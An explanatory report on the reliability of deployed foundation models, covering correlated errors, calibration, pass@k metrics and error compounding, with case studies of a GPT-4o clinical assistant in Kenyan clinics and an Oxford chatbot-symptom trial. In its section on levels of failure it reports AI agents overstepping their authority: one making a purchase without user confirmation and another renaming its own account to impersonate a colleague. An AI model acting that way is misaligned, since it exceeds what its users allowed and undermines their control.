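# Reliability of foundation models in real-world use

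## What reliability means for a foundation model in use

A foundation model is a large AI model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many different tasks. The language models behind chatbots and coding assistants are the best-known kind, and others handle images or speech. Stanford University researchers introduced the term in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021). They chose the word "foundation" partly because such a model is incomplete and becomes a product only once somebody adapts it. A company adapting a model typically writes instructions for it (the prompt), connects it to documents and software tools, and has staff check the output. Reliability is how dependably this whole arrangement does its intended job, under stated conditions and over a stated period.

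### One model behind many products

By 2021 almost every leading language system was derived from one of a few base models, including BERT, which Google's search engine used. Bommasani and colleagues call this homogenization and warn that it creates "single points of failure". Both improvements and defects in a base model can reach every product built on it. If a base model tends to overlook the word "no" in phrases such as "no history of seizures", a hospital's note-taking tool and an unrelated insurer's claims reader can both inherit the fault.

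Using models from different vendors protects against errors less than one might expect, because different models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 language models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose at random among three wrong options. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some agreement above chance is to be expected, since some wrong options are more plausible than others. This may also partly explain why more accurate models agreed more in their errors, as the questions they still miss are more likely to include a plausible wrong option. Whatever the cause, a company that relies on two models to catch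 each other's mistakes can miss the ones they share.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each of 20 firms interviews the top quarter of applicants. If the firms ranked applicants independently, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model instead, about 20% got none. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cautions that the number of providers in a system may overstate its diversity.

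### Capability and reliability

Reliability is whether a model succeeds when someone needs it to. It differs from capability, which is what the model can do. A test score roughly measures capability by counting successes on a fixed set of tasks, though whether the test measures the right ability is a further problem, known as construct validity.

The distinction between accuracy and reliability matters most for agents, meaning models that use tools to take several steps toward a goal, though usage of the term varies a good deal (Lassiter and Bent, 2026, *Defining AI Agents*). In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) propose twelve metrics besides accuracy. They point out that accuracy cannot distinguish an agent that fails on predictable tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably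 on the rest may make a useful assistant if a person reviews everything it produces. The same agent may be unacceptable if its output is the final action, as when it issues refunds without human review.

The distinction between accuracy and reliability will remain as models improve, unless they reach a success rate of 100%. Across 15 models released over 24 months, Rabanser and colleagues found large gains in accuracy but only small gains in their overall reliability score. They present that score as one of several defensible ways to combine the metrics, so its exact rate of improvement deserves less weight than the gap between the two trends.

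### What a claim of reliability has to contain

"The assistant is 95% reliable" has no definite meaning on its own. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) applies the engineering standards used for aircraft and machinery to AI, and requires any such claim to define failure, describe the operating conditions and provide evidence.

The definition of failure has to cover how the system worked as well as its output. A system that issues a correct refund but exposes another customer's data has failed. Pan and colleagues also count a correct answer reached through unsound reasoning as a failure. This strict rule is hard to apply because, as they acknowledge, the reasoning a language model writes out may not be the process that produced its answer. The rule makes most sense where the reasoning is used to authorize an action.

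Operating conditions are the users, inputs, tools and settings for which the claim is supposed to hold, including the changes and attacks that the operator expects. The evidence comes from tests before release and monitoring afterwards, and failure counts need a denominator. Pan and colleagues illustrate this with self-driving cars, whose operators in California must report every disengagement, an exit from autonomous mode. Between December 2017 and November 2019, Waymo had 224 disengagements and Zoox had 58, but Waymo's rate per 1,000 miles driven was 0.083 and Zoox's was 0.593, about seven times as high. The choice of which failure to count also matters, because a disengagement is not a crash and the count misses dangerous driving in which nobody took over. For AI agents, the denominator might be hours of work or tool calls, but published incident reports rarely include one.

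Evidence of reliability also describes only one configuration, so it may no longer apply after somebody changes the model, the prompt, the tools or the document collection. Pan and colleagues ask operators to record each change and retest whatever it affects. They give the example of a maintenance assistant that retrieves a superseded procedure. The language model presents the procedure as current, the technician follows it, and the repair goes wrong, even though no component appears to have failed when examined alone.

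### Four levels of failure

Pan and colleagues distinguish four levels at which failures of this kind can occur. At the component level, the model, its data, its document search or its servers malfunction. For example, Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer inaccurate information about bereavement fares, and the case went before a Canadian tribunal. The failure is visible in the chatbot's statement alone.

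When the operating loop fails, each output can look plausible while the sequence goes wrong. The agent may pick the wrong tool, skip a check, or retry without limit. For example, an agent that books a restaurant table but receives no confirmation because of a network fault may book again, leaving the diner with two tables. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark in which simple retries after a lost confirmation duplicated the action in 53% of trials.

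Conduct concerns whether the agent acts within its authority. The agent may carry out its steps competently and still do something it had no permission to do. For example, OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, made a purchase without its user's confirmation. Rabanser and colleagues list this incident among their motivating cases.

Network and governance failures arise between agents, or between agents and the organization responsible for them. In a hypothetical company, one agent summarizes customers' complaints, another drafts replies and a third approves them. The summary omits a customer's nut allergy. The approving agent can't detect the omission because it receives only the summary and the draft, which match, and no employee has the job of comparing either with the original letter.

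A single incident can involve failures at more than one level. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of some code. Logged into the company chat as an administrator, the agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then waited 81 turns for a reply until the run ended. Renaming the account was a failure of conduct, while the waiting was a failure of the loop, which had no step where the agent checked whether its message had gone to the right person.

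### Shift, hallucination and knowing when to stop

Distribution shift is a difference between the data developers used to train or test a model and the data it receives in use. The inputs may change, as when a clinic that used to treat adults starts seeing children, or the right answer may change for inputs that look the same, as when a government moves a tax threshold. In either case, accuracy can drop even though the software hasn't changed.

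Hallucination is output that states something false or unsupported as if it were fact. It can occur even when conditions in use match those in testing. Deloitte Australia gave the Australian government a report containing nonexistent references and a fabricated court quotation, both apparently generated by an AI system.

A system can avoid some of these errors by abstaining, which means declining to answer or passing the case to a person instead of guessing. Pan and colleagues count this as reliable behavior when the system detects that it lacks support for a conclusion. Abstention needs a limit, though, because a system that always abstains makes no mistakes but completes no tasks. Wang and colleagues therefore measure task completion and safe stopping separately.

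A model can abstain usefully only if there is some signal of when it is likely to be wrong, usually a confidence score. This score should be calibrated, meaning that stated confidence matches the observed success rate, so answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. It should also have good discrimination, meaning that it separates right answers from wrong ones.

A model can be well calibrated but poor at discriminating between its right and wrong answers, or the reverse. For example, a model that gets 80 of 100 questions right and attaches a confidence of 80% to every answer is perfectly calibrated. But its confidence scores are useless for deciding which answers to pass to a person, because a threshold of 75% lets all 20 errors through and a threshold of 85% sends all 100 answers for review. The usual measure of discrimination, the AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen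 right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Here every pair ties, so the AUROC is 0.5, the same as random guessing.

Suppose that a different model also gets 80 right, but reports 90% confidence in each of those and 70% in each of the 20 it gets wrong. A threshold of 80% catches every error, and the AUROC is 1. The model is poorly calibrated, though, because it is right every time it reports 90% confidence and wrong every time it reports 70%. The average gap between confidence and success is 22 percentage points. This model is clearly the better one for sorting cases, provided that somebody knows where to set the threshold.

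Rabanser and colleagues asked agents to rate their confidence after finishing each task. Recent models were noticeably better calibrated. On GAIA, a set of tasks that involve web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning, discrimination had not noticeably improved, and in some of the newest models it had worsened. An operator may therefore get a fair estimate of how often such an agent fails without learning which results to check.

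### Repeated attempts: pass@k and pass^k

A language model can produce different outcomes when given the same task twice. Rabanser and colleagues saw variation even after they turned off deliberate randomness wherever the settings allowed, because rounding in the arithmetic and the load on the server can alter the output. Researchers therefore run each task several times and report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed.

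If c of m runs on a task succeeded, then, in the notation of *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), the estimates for that task are

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The formulas go through every possible group of k runs and count the share with at least one success, or with successes only. Averaging over tasks gives the score.

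Two agents can both succeed 80% of the time but differ in how they perform over repeated attempts. The variable agent has a 0.8 probability of success on each attempt at any task. The fixed agent always solves the same 80% of tasks and never solves the others. Given five attempts at a task, the variable agent fails all of them with probability 0.2⁵ = 0.00032 and succeeds on all of them with probability 0.8⁵ = 0.328. The fixed agent gets the same result on every attempt at a given task.

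| | Average success | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variable agent | 0.80 | 0.9997 | 0.33 |
| Fixed agent | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Which agent is better depends on the work. Retrying helps with the variable agent if there is a way to check the result, such as a test suite for code, and failed attempts do no harm. Retrying is harder after the agent has wrongly issued a refund. The fixed agent suits an operator who can find out which tasks it fails and send those to people.

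More generally, when tasks differ in difficulty, pass^k is higher and pass@k is lower than the average success rate would give if every task were equally hard. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves this and suggests using the gap as a quick test for hidden differences in difficulty. Real agents lie between the two extremes. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites an analysis of repeated runs published by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. In that analysis, 83% of the sets of runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

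*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) measures how consistently agents succeed or fail on the same task. It reports results for 18 models, each run 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of attempts, and it succeeded in all 20 runs on 47.5% of tasks. If every task had been equally hard for it, the second figure would have been about 0.03%, so its failures were concentrated in particular tasks. Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller model, succeeded in 51.7% of attempts. It solved 89.4% of tasks at least once, which on its own would make it look like a very strong agent, but it solved only 10.9% every time. On nearly four tasks in five, it sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed.

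Coding agents show a similar spread. *SWE Atlas* (2026) treats pass@3 as a measure of capability and pass^3 as a measure of reliability, and agents' pass@3 scores were two to three times their pass^3 scores. However, a few runs are weak evidence of an agent's reliability on a single task. An agent with a true success rate of 90% passes all five of five runs 59% of the time, and *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) cautions that a perfect record does not establish a success probability of one.

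### Long tasks and the compounding of errors

Errors also compound within a single attempt. If a task takes twenty steps and each has a 99% chance of going right, the chance that all twenty do is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. At 69 steps it falls below one half. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) shows that an agent with accuracy p per step can complete about ln(s)/ln(p) steps before its chance of an error-free run drops to s. For s = 50%, raising p from 99% to 99.9% increases that number from 69 steps to 693, so a seemingly small gain per step can make much longer tasks feasible.

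The calculation assumes that every step has the same accuracy, that errors are independent, and that one error ruins the task. Each of these assumptions can be false.

A model's earlier errors can make later ones more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each paired with a number. In each turn they named a word, and the model had to add its number to a running total, which required no planning or outside knowledge. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no mistakes. The researchers then inserted mistakes into the record of earlier turns. The more mistakes they inserted, the worse the models did at turn 100. Models that wrote out their reasoning before answering did not show this effect, so it may be weaker in many current systems.

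The pattern is harder to interpret outside the laboratory. Wang and colleagues report that edits by an older coding agent, built on GPT-4, eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. A failed edit may make the next one harder, or both may equally fail because the file is difficult.

Agents can also recover from their errors. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) found that agents working in browsers and desktop applications corrected 725 of their 1,403 errors without help, often within a few steps. In contrast, *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) had six agents resume their own failed runs midway, without warning them that anything was wrong. Five of the six noticed the inherited error less than a third of the time, and most runs failed even after the agent had noticed. The results are compatible because the samples differ.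 Duan and colleagues counted every slip, including typing into the wrong box, whereas the second study used only failed runs, which by selection contain an error that the agent did not repair.

Even a modest ability to recover from errors greatly reduces the share of runs that fail. In an illustrative model from Wang and colleagues, an error-free run has a 3% chance of picking up an error at each step, and a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing permanently at each step. Without recovery, about 10% of runs have not failed after 100 steps. This rises to about 60% if the agent has a 25% chance of repairing an existing error at each step.

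Researchers disagree about whether the risk of failure rises or falls as a task goes on. METR plots agents' success against how long each task takes people, and several analysts have concluded from the curve that the risk falls. Zhao shows that the curve is not enough to tell, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with constant risk, produces the same shape. Repeated runs of the same task are more informative. In METR's earlier data, such runs by five leading models are evidence against a constant or falling risk, but this conclusion rests on assumptions that cannot be checked with the data. In the later data, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times.

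Multiplying error rates across agents is also misleading if their errors overlap. Suppose two models each err on 10% of cases and one checks the other. Both will be wrong on 1% of cases if their errors are independent, but on 10% if they err on the same cases. Pan and colleagues advise against multiplying the reliabilities of components without evidence that they fail independently. The overlap in errors that Kim and colleagues measured makes independence a poor default assumption. When they used one model to grade others, it scored weaker models too high because it marked wrong answers as correct wherever it made the same mistake.

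## A clinical assistant in Kenyan primary care

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi that provide primary and urgent care day and night. Most patients see a clinical officer, a practitioner with three years of training and a one-year internship who diagnoses and prescribes independently. In February 2024 Penda added a tool called AI Consult to its electronic medical record. The tool sends the clinician's notes to GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI, and displays the model's comments on them. Evidence on whether this helps comes from a test on written cases, an audit of records, a comparison of error rates and a randomized trial. The results look less impressive the more directly patients' health is measured.

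### From a button to a traffic light

In the first version, clinicians who wanted advice clicked a button and chose one of several prompts, such as a full consultation or a short summary. The software then sent the model everything entered so far about the visit, without the patient's identity. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) reports that use rose from 4% of visits to 47% in eight months. Clinicians tended to skip the tool when a case looked familiar. This is a weakness of any tool that gives advice only on request, because a clinician who is confident but wrong has no reason to ask. Some clinicians also lost trust in the advice when the tool recommended drugs unavailable in Kenya or classified a local cough syrup as an antibiotic.

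The second version, introduced in January 2025, gives advice without being asked. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) describes how it works. Whenever the clinician finishes typing in an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medications, the record system sends the notes to GPT-4o. The prompt describes Penda's clinics, summarizes the relevant guidelines and gives examples of minor and serious problems. The model returns a color, a reason and a suggested action. Green produces a checkmark, and yellow produces a bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red produces a pop-up that the clinician has to acknowledge before continuing, but the clinician still makes the decision.

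In one case, a clinician prescribed the antibiotic metronidazole for a 17-month-old with diarrhea. The stool test had found no parasites, so a red alert recommended stopping the drug and continuing rehydration. The clinician removed the prescription.

Much of the development work concerned timing problems that even a model with perfect medical knowledge would have run into. Penda first tried calling the model when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and was reluctant to reverse it. In another early design, when a clinician acknowledged a red alert, the software checked the half-written notes again, which could produce a string of inappropriate pop-ups. After launch, responses slowed because many clinicians were using the tool at once, and engineers had to rewrite the software to bring the average response time below three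 seconds.

### Written cases

Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, tested whether language models have enough knowledge to advise on Kenyan cases. They gave five models and 51 Kenyan doctors 507 short cases written by Kenyan nurses. Six family physicians scored the answers from 1 to 5 on eleven qualities, without being told who had written them. The doctors averaged 2.86 for agreement with medical guidelines, while the models' averages ranged from 4.25 to 4.72. The doctors averaged 2.58 for avoiding the omission of critical information, while the models' averages ranged from 4.16 to 4.68.

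Several features of the comparison favored the models. The doctors wrote by hand, as if advising a nurse, and their median answer was 100 words long. The researchers told the models to answer as a professor of primary healthcare, and median answer lengths ranged from 377 to 1,015 words across models. Longer answers are less likely to omit something, and the graders may have recognized the models' answers by their length. More than half of the doctors had less than a year of experience. However, the researchers discarded 231 poor or incomplete answers from doctors before drawing the sample, which probably raised the doctors' scores.

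The graders also often disagreed with each other. Their weighted kappa, a measure that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from −0.10 to 0.55 depending on the quality and the source of the answer.

Even so, the gap is large enough to suggest that the models could understand the nurses' English and give advice that experienced Kenyan physicians rate highly. But the benchmark included neither GPT-4o nor AI Consult, so it is only indirect evidence about the tool. It also didn't require clinicians to read the advice during a busy shift and decide whether to change a plan.

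### What clinicians did with the advice

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, audited 1,469 visits from July to September 2024, when clinicians were using the first version. For each visit, a Kenyan physician compared the clinician's original notes, the model's advice and the final notes. The sample covers only the full consultation prompt, which accounted for 15% of uses in Obong'o and colleagues' data because most clinicians preferred the short summary.

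The reviewers found hallucinations in 50 responses, or 3.4%. Fourteen involved a misread drug name or abbreviation. For example, a clinician wrote "FGC" for "fair general condition", and the model read it as "female genital circumcision". In other cases the model misjudged a measurement, such as when it flagged an oxygen saturation of 95% as abnormal even though Nairobi is at an altitude of about 1,800 meters. This second kind of error looks more like distribution shift than invention, because the model applied a standard that suits patients at lower altitudes.

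Potentially harmful advice was more common than hallucination. The reviewers found it in 115 of the 1,469 responses (7.8%) and classed 37 of these as major concerns. The most frequent problem was an inappropriate medication. Yet the reviewers rated all but 14 responses as wholly or mostly in line with local guidelines, so at least 101 of the potentially harmful ones received that rating.

The harmful advice appeared wholly or partly in the final notes in 67 of the 115 cases (58%). In 118 records, the assistant's advice reduced a risk already present in the clinician's notes, removing it fully in 67 (the repeated number is a coincidence) and partly in 51.

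By these counts, the tool reduced risk more often than it added it. But Agweyu and colleagues also conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice than on helpful advice, comparing 58% with 22%. The second percentage depends on what one divides the 118 by, and the audit's own figures allow at least three choices:

| Denominator | Records | Share in which risk fell |
|---|---|---|
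| Records whose original notes raised a safety concern | 547 | 22% |
| Records with an existing risk, as counted in a later question about whether the advice reduced it | 666 | 18% |
| Records in which the advice about a risk was helpful, whether or not the clinician used it | 480 | 25% |

The paper presents its 22% as the share of helpful advice that clinicians followed, but the denominator, 547, is a count of risky notes, including some where the advice didn't help. The third row is closer to the intended meaning because its denominator is the sum of the 118 successes and the 362 records in which the clinician continued with a risky plan despite helpful advice.

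All three shares are far below 58%, but inertia alone could produce much of that gap, so it doesn't show that clinicians preferred bad advice. A later check found that most of the major concerns were omissions, as when the model endorsed a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down. A clinician can "adopt" an endorsement by doing nothing, but has to change the notes to reduce a risk. In 62% of the visits, clinicians changed nothing in response to the advice.

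Reviewers checked follow-up records and found no patients injured by the harmful advice. The audit cannot show whether the tool improved care overall, because it had no comparison group and clinicians chose which cases to ask about.

### Fewer errors in the notes

Penda and OpenAI ran a comparison from January 30 to April 18, 2025. Penda randomly gave half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics access to the second version. For the other half, the software generated the same alerts but hid them, so the researchers could see what the tool would have flagged. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits in total, although their two groups add up to 39,579.

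A panel of 108 physicians graded a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main period, from March 1, clinicians with the tool made fewer errors in all four categories:

| Type of error | Relative reduction | Visits per error avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the history and examining the patient | 32% | 11.3 |
| Ordering tests | 10% | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18.1 |
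| Treatment | 13% | 13.9 |

The last two columns also show how common the errors were. One treatment error avoided per 13.9 visits is a drop of about 7 percentage points. If that is a 13% reduction, about 57% of visits without the tool contained a treatment error, as did about half of visits with it. The graders defined errors broadly, including unnecessary antibiotics and missing referrals.

The tool had little effect at first. In February, treatment errors were only 4% lower with it, a difference that chance could explain, and clinicians who saw the red alerts left almost as many problems unresolved as those who didn't. Penda then told each clinician how often their visits ended with an unresolved red alert and how this compared with their colleagues, and respected peers offered coaching. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20%, compared with about 40% in the group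 without visible alerts. Penda had also been fixing the software during February, so the feedback and coaching may not explain the whole drop. Either way, the error reductions came from the tool combined with an active campaign to get clinicians to use it.

Clinicians also seemed to learn from the alerts. The share of visits in which at least one part came back red on its first check fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool and hardly changed among the others.

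A more serious concern is that the graders may have been measuring paperwork rather than care (a problem of construct validity). They saw only the notes, and the tool encourages clinicians to write more. By the end of the study, the median note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without. A clinician who always listens to the patient's chest, but now writes it down because of an alert, gets a better grade for the same care. This could explain part of the large improvement in histories. It is a weaker explanation for the drop in inappropriate medications, since a prescription is an action as well as a record.

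The reduction in treatment errors was 13% when physicians graded the visits and 22% when OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that a model may grade notes too generously if another model helped shape them. The physicians' grades are the safer evidence, although the physicians agreed only modestly with each other about which visits contained errors.

The evidence on patient outcomes was much weaker. In follow-up calls eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the group with the tool and 4.3% in the group without it said they were not feeling better. This difference could easily be due to chance, and fewer than 40% of patients answered the call. Whether patients seek care elsewhere can also be a misleading measure of quality, because those who received inappropriate medication were less likely to do so (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate medication (12.3%).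 A tool that prevents unnecessary prescriptions might therefore leave some patients less satisfied.

Two patients whose cases reached Penda's safety reporting system died, one in each group. In both cases the model had produced red alerts about the danger. The clinician in the comparison group could not see them. The patient in the tool group was an infant with low oxygen, and the alerts recommended giving oxygen. Nobody knows whether the infant's clinician saw them, because red alerts did not yet display reliably in the first weeks.

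OpenAI has since cited the error reductions as evidence from live deployment on a product page for its healthcare version of ChatGPT. The reductions are evidence that visits received better grades, but finding out whether patients did better required a different study.

### The randomized trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports that study, which enrolled 9,691 patients at all 16 clinics between April and July 2025. The researchers randomized the 103 clinical officers, 52 to work with the second version and 51 to work without it. Randomizing patients would have required each clinician to switch the tool on and off, and to disregard what they had learned from it when it was off.

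The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, defined as returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, or suffering a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants who did not know which group each patient was in phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of six Kenyan family physicians judged the reported events.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and between clinicians, the odds ratio was 0.77, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.08. Because failures are rare, this ratio means roughly a 23% lower risk with the tool, but the interval includes 1, so the result is compatible with no effect.

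The raw rates slightly favor care without the tool, but the adjusted ratio leans toward the tool. This can happen when clinics have different failure rates and the two groups are spread unevenly across them. In this study, the Zimmerman clinic contributed 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without, while the Pipeline clinic contributed 90 with it and 585 without.

In an invented example with two clinics, Clinic A has the sicker patients, and most of them happen to see a clinician who has the tool.

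| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 16 of 400 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) |
| Both | 33 of 1,400 (2.4%) | 26 of 1,400 (1.9%) |

The tool cuts failures by a quarter at each clinic, but the failure rate for all clinics combined is higher with the tool than without it, which is an example of Simpson's paradox. Adjusting for clinic recovers the benefit because it compares results with and without the tool within the same clinic.

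The adjusted ratio is therefore the better estimate in the real trial too, but it rests on only 196 failures, or about 12 per clinic. Agweyu and colleagues also report that the estimates favored the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics. Their statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate toward the overall average, so the 14 results are not independent and provide weaker support than the count suggests.

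Eight more patients had treatment failures in the tool group than in the comparison group. WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) described the result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant, which readers could easily take to mean that fewer patients in the tool group had failures.

### Why the trial could miss a benefit

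When about 95 failures are expected in each group, the two counts will typically differ by about a dozen through chance alone. A trial can detect an effect only if it is clearly larger than this chance difference.

The researchers planned for 9,000 patients, enough to detect a halving of failures from 2% to 1%, which is a large effect to expect from a tool that comments on notes. Smaller effects require many more patients, because the number needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the difference. Based on the trial's own plan, detecting a drop from 2% to about 1.55%, in line with the adjusted ratio, would take roughly 50,000 patients. WEMU reports that Bilal Mateen, a co-author of the trial, estimated that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000.

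The event rate in the control group was 2.0%, exactly what Agweyu and colleagues had assumed in their calculation, although they attribute the limited precision partly to a lower event rate than they had anticipated. The size of the effect they had hoped for was the more important problem.

Other features of the trial probably made the groups more alike. It began in the same network four days after the earlier study ended, so many clinicians in the control group had probably used some version of the tool and learned from it. Clinicians from both groups worked side by side and could exchange ideas. A configuration error also briefly gave some clinicians in the control group access to the tool.

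### Better notes, similar outcomes

The trial did reproduce the improvement in notes. The panel reviewed 2,000 visits and found that clinicians with the tool had higher odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74) and an appropriate treatment plan (1.71). Several factors could keep these improvements from leading to better health for patients.

Most errors in primary care do not lead to a treatment failure within two weeks. Graders in the earlier study judged that more than half of visits without the tool contained a treatment error, while only about 2% of patients in the trial had a treatment failure. Many patients have infections that clear up whatever the clinician does. An unnecessary antibiotic is an error, but the patient usually recovers anyway, and the harm from antibiotic resistance falls mostly on other people later.

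Some benefits also take longer than 14 days to appear. A clinical officer told WEMU about a four-month-old with what looked like a cold. An alert about the child's fast heart rate prompted her to listen to his heart, and she heard a sign of a defect that a specialist later confirmed. She said she would have sent him home without the alert. If she had, the trial might well have recorded no failure, because a missed diagnosis counts only if somebody discovers it. A single case can't show how often the outcome measure might miss such a benefit.

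Clinicians also left much of the advice unused. The panel examined 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the clinician's decision justified in 284 cases and unjustified in 716. Even if all 232 rejections were unjustified, clinicians followed at least part of the advice in the other 484 unjustified cases. The typical problem may therefore have been following only part of the advice, such as correcting one of two problems listed in an alert, rather than rejecting all of it.

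The trial offered no incentives to follow the advice, unlike the main period of the earlier study. It is therefore a fairer test of simply installing the tool, but a less favorable test of what the tool could achieve with continued coaching.

A newer model would not by itself solve this problem, because most of the red alerts were already sound. It could help with dangers that GPT-4o missed. In the earlier study, these included a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy and a positive test for a stomach infection that the clinician had overlooked. A review of alerts can't measure such omissions, because it only covers cases where the model raised a concern.

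### Two readings of the result

One reading of the trial is that the tool does little for patients and mainly improves what clinicians write. The researchers found no clear difference in correct antibiotic use, antimalarial prescribing, or the diagnosis and treatment of high blood pressure. One might expect some of these to improve if clinicians were practicing much better medicine. The confidence interval also excludes the halving of failures that the trial was designed to detect.

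Alternatively, the tool may have a modest benefit that the trial was too small to establish. The best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. Comparisons of specific actions were also imprecise. The plausible range for the odds of correct antibiotic use ran from about half to one and a half times the odds without the tool. Antibiotic spending was $0.15 lower per patient with the tool, which suggests that some prescribing changed, although the researchers chose this analysis after the trial. Penda already audited its clinicians regularly, so a clinic with weaker supervision might benefit more.

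The trial cannot settle which of these readings is correct. The interval does not justify either the abstract's statement that the tool "did not reduce treatment failure" or a claim that it made patients healthier. It does support the conclusion that a large benefit is unlikely. The evidence on rare harms is weaker, because 14 patients with the tool and 17 without it died or went to hospital, which is too few to compare the groups' safety precisely.

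A modest benefit might be enough to justify a clinic's use of the tool. GPT-4o cost about 4 cents per patient in the trial. If the best estimate is right, that is $8 in model fees for each failure avoided. If the tool prevented only one failure per 1,000 patients, the fees would still be only $40 per failure avoided. These figures exclude software, training and clinicians' time, which could easily cost more than the model. In the earlier study, the median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it, whereas in the trial it took 11 minutes in both groups. If acting on the advice usually requires longer visits like those in the earlier study, clinicians' time is the tool's main cost.

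## Members of the public asking chatbots about symptoms

In Penda's clinics, a trained clinician takes the history, writes the notes and decides what to do about the model's comments. People who ask a chatbot about their own symptoms have to describe them and decide what to do about the answer without training. Qazinform's *Before asking AI about your symptoms, read this guide* cites a March 2026 survey in which 32% of American adults said they had used AI for health information in the previous year. In a British survey, 15% of adults said they had used AI for health advice instead of contacting a doctor or another health service.

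*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial at the University of Oxford that tested whether chatbots help people assess symptoms. When given a full written case, three language models nearly always named a relevant condition. People using the same models named one about a third of the time, less often than people who used their ordinary sources.

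### The Oxford trial

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about conditions ranging from a common cold to a subarachnoid hemorrhage, a bleed around the brain. Each scenario described the person's symptoms, lifestyle and medical history, along with some irrelevant details. The doctors revised the scenarios until they agreed on the best of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors then listed the conditions worth considering in each case, without knowing the intended answers.

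The researchers recruited 1,298 UK adults online between August and October 2024 and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups chatted with GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which for most people was a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Participants completed up to two scenarios each, giving 600 responses per group. In each scenario, they chose a course of action and named the conditions behind their choice. The researchers marked the named conditions as correct if they included at least one from the doctors' list.

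| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the best course of action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using these models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Control group | over 40% | no significant difference from chatbot users |

The percentage of the control group that named a relevant condition comes from Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*. Bean and colleagues report that the control group had 1.76 times the odds of chatbot users of doing so, which implies a percentage of at most about 48%. Chatbot users were clearly worse on this question, though the paper's abstract describes them as "no better than the control group" on both questions.

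The gap between the models alone and the people using them may be somewhat exaggerated. The scoring ignored wrong answers, so naming more conditions raised the chance of including a correct one. People named only 1.33 conditions on average. If the models named more when they answered alone, part of their advantage came from naming more conditions.

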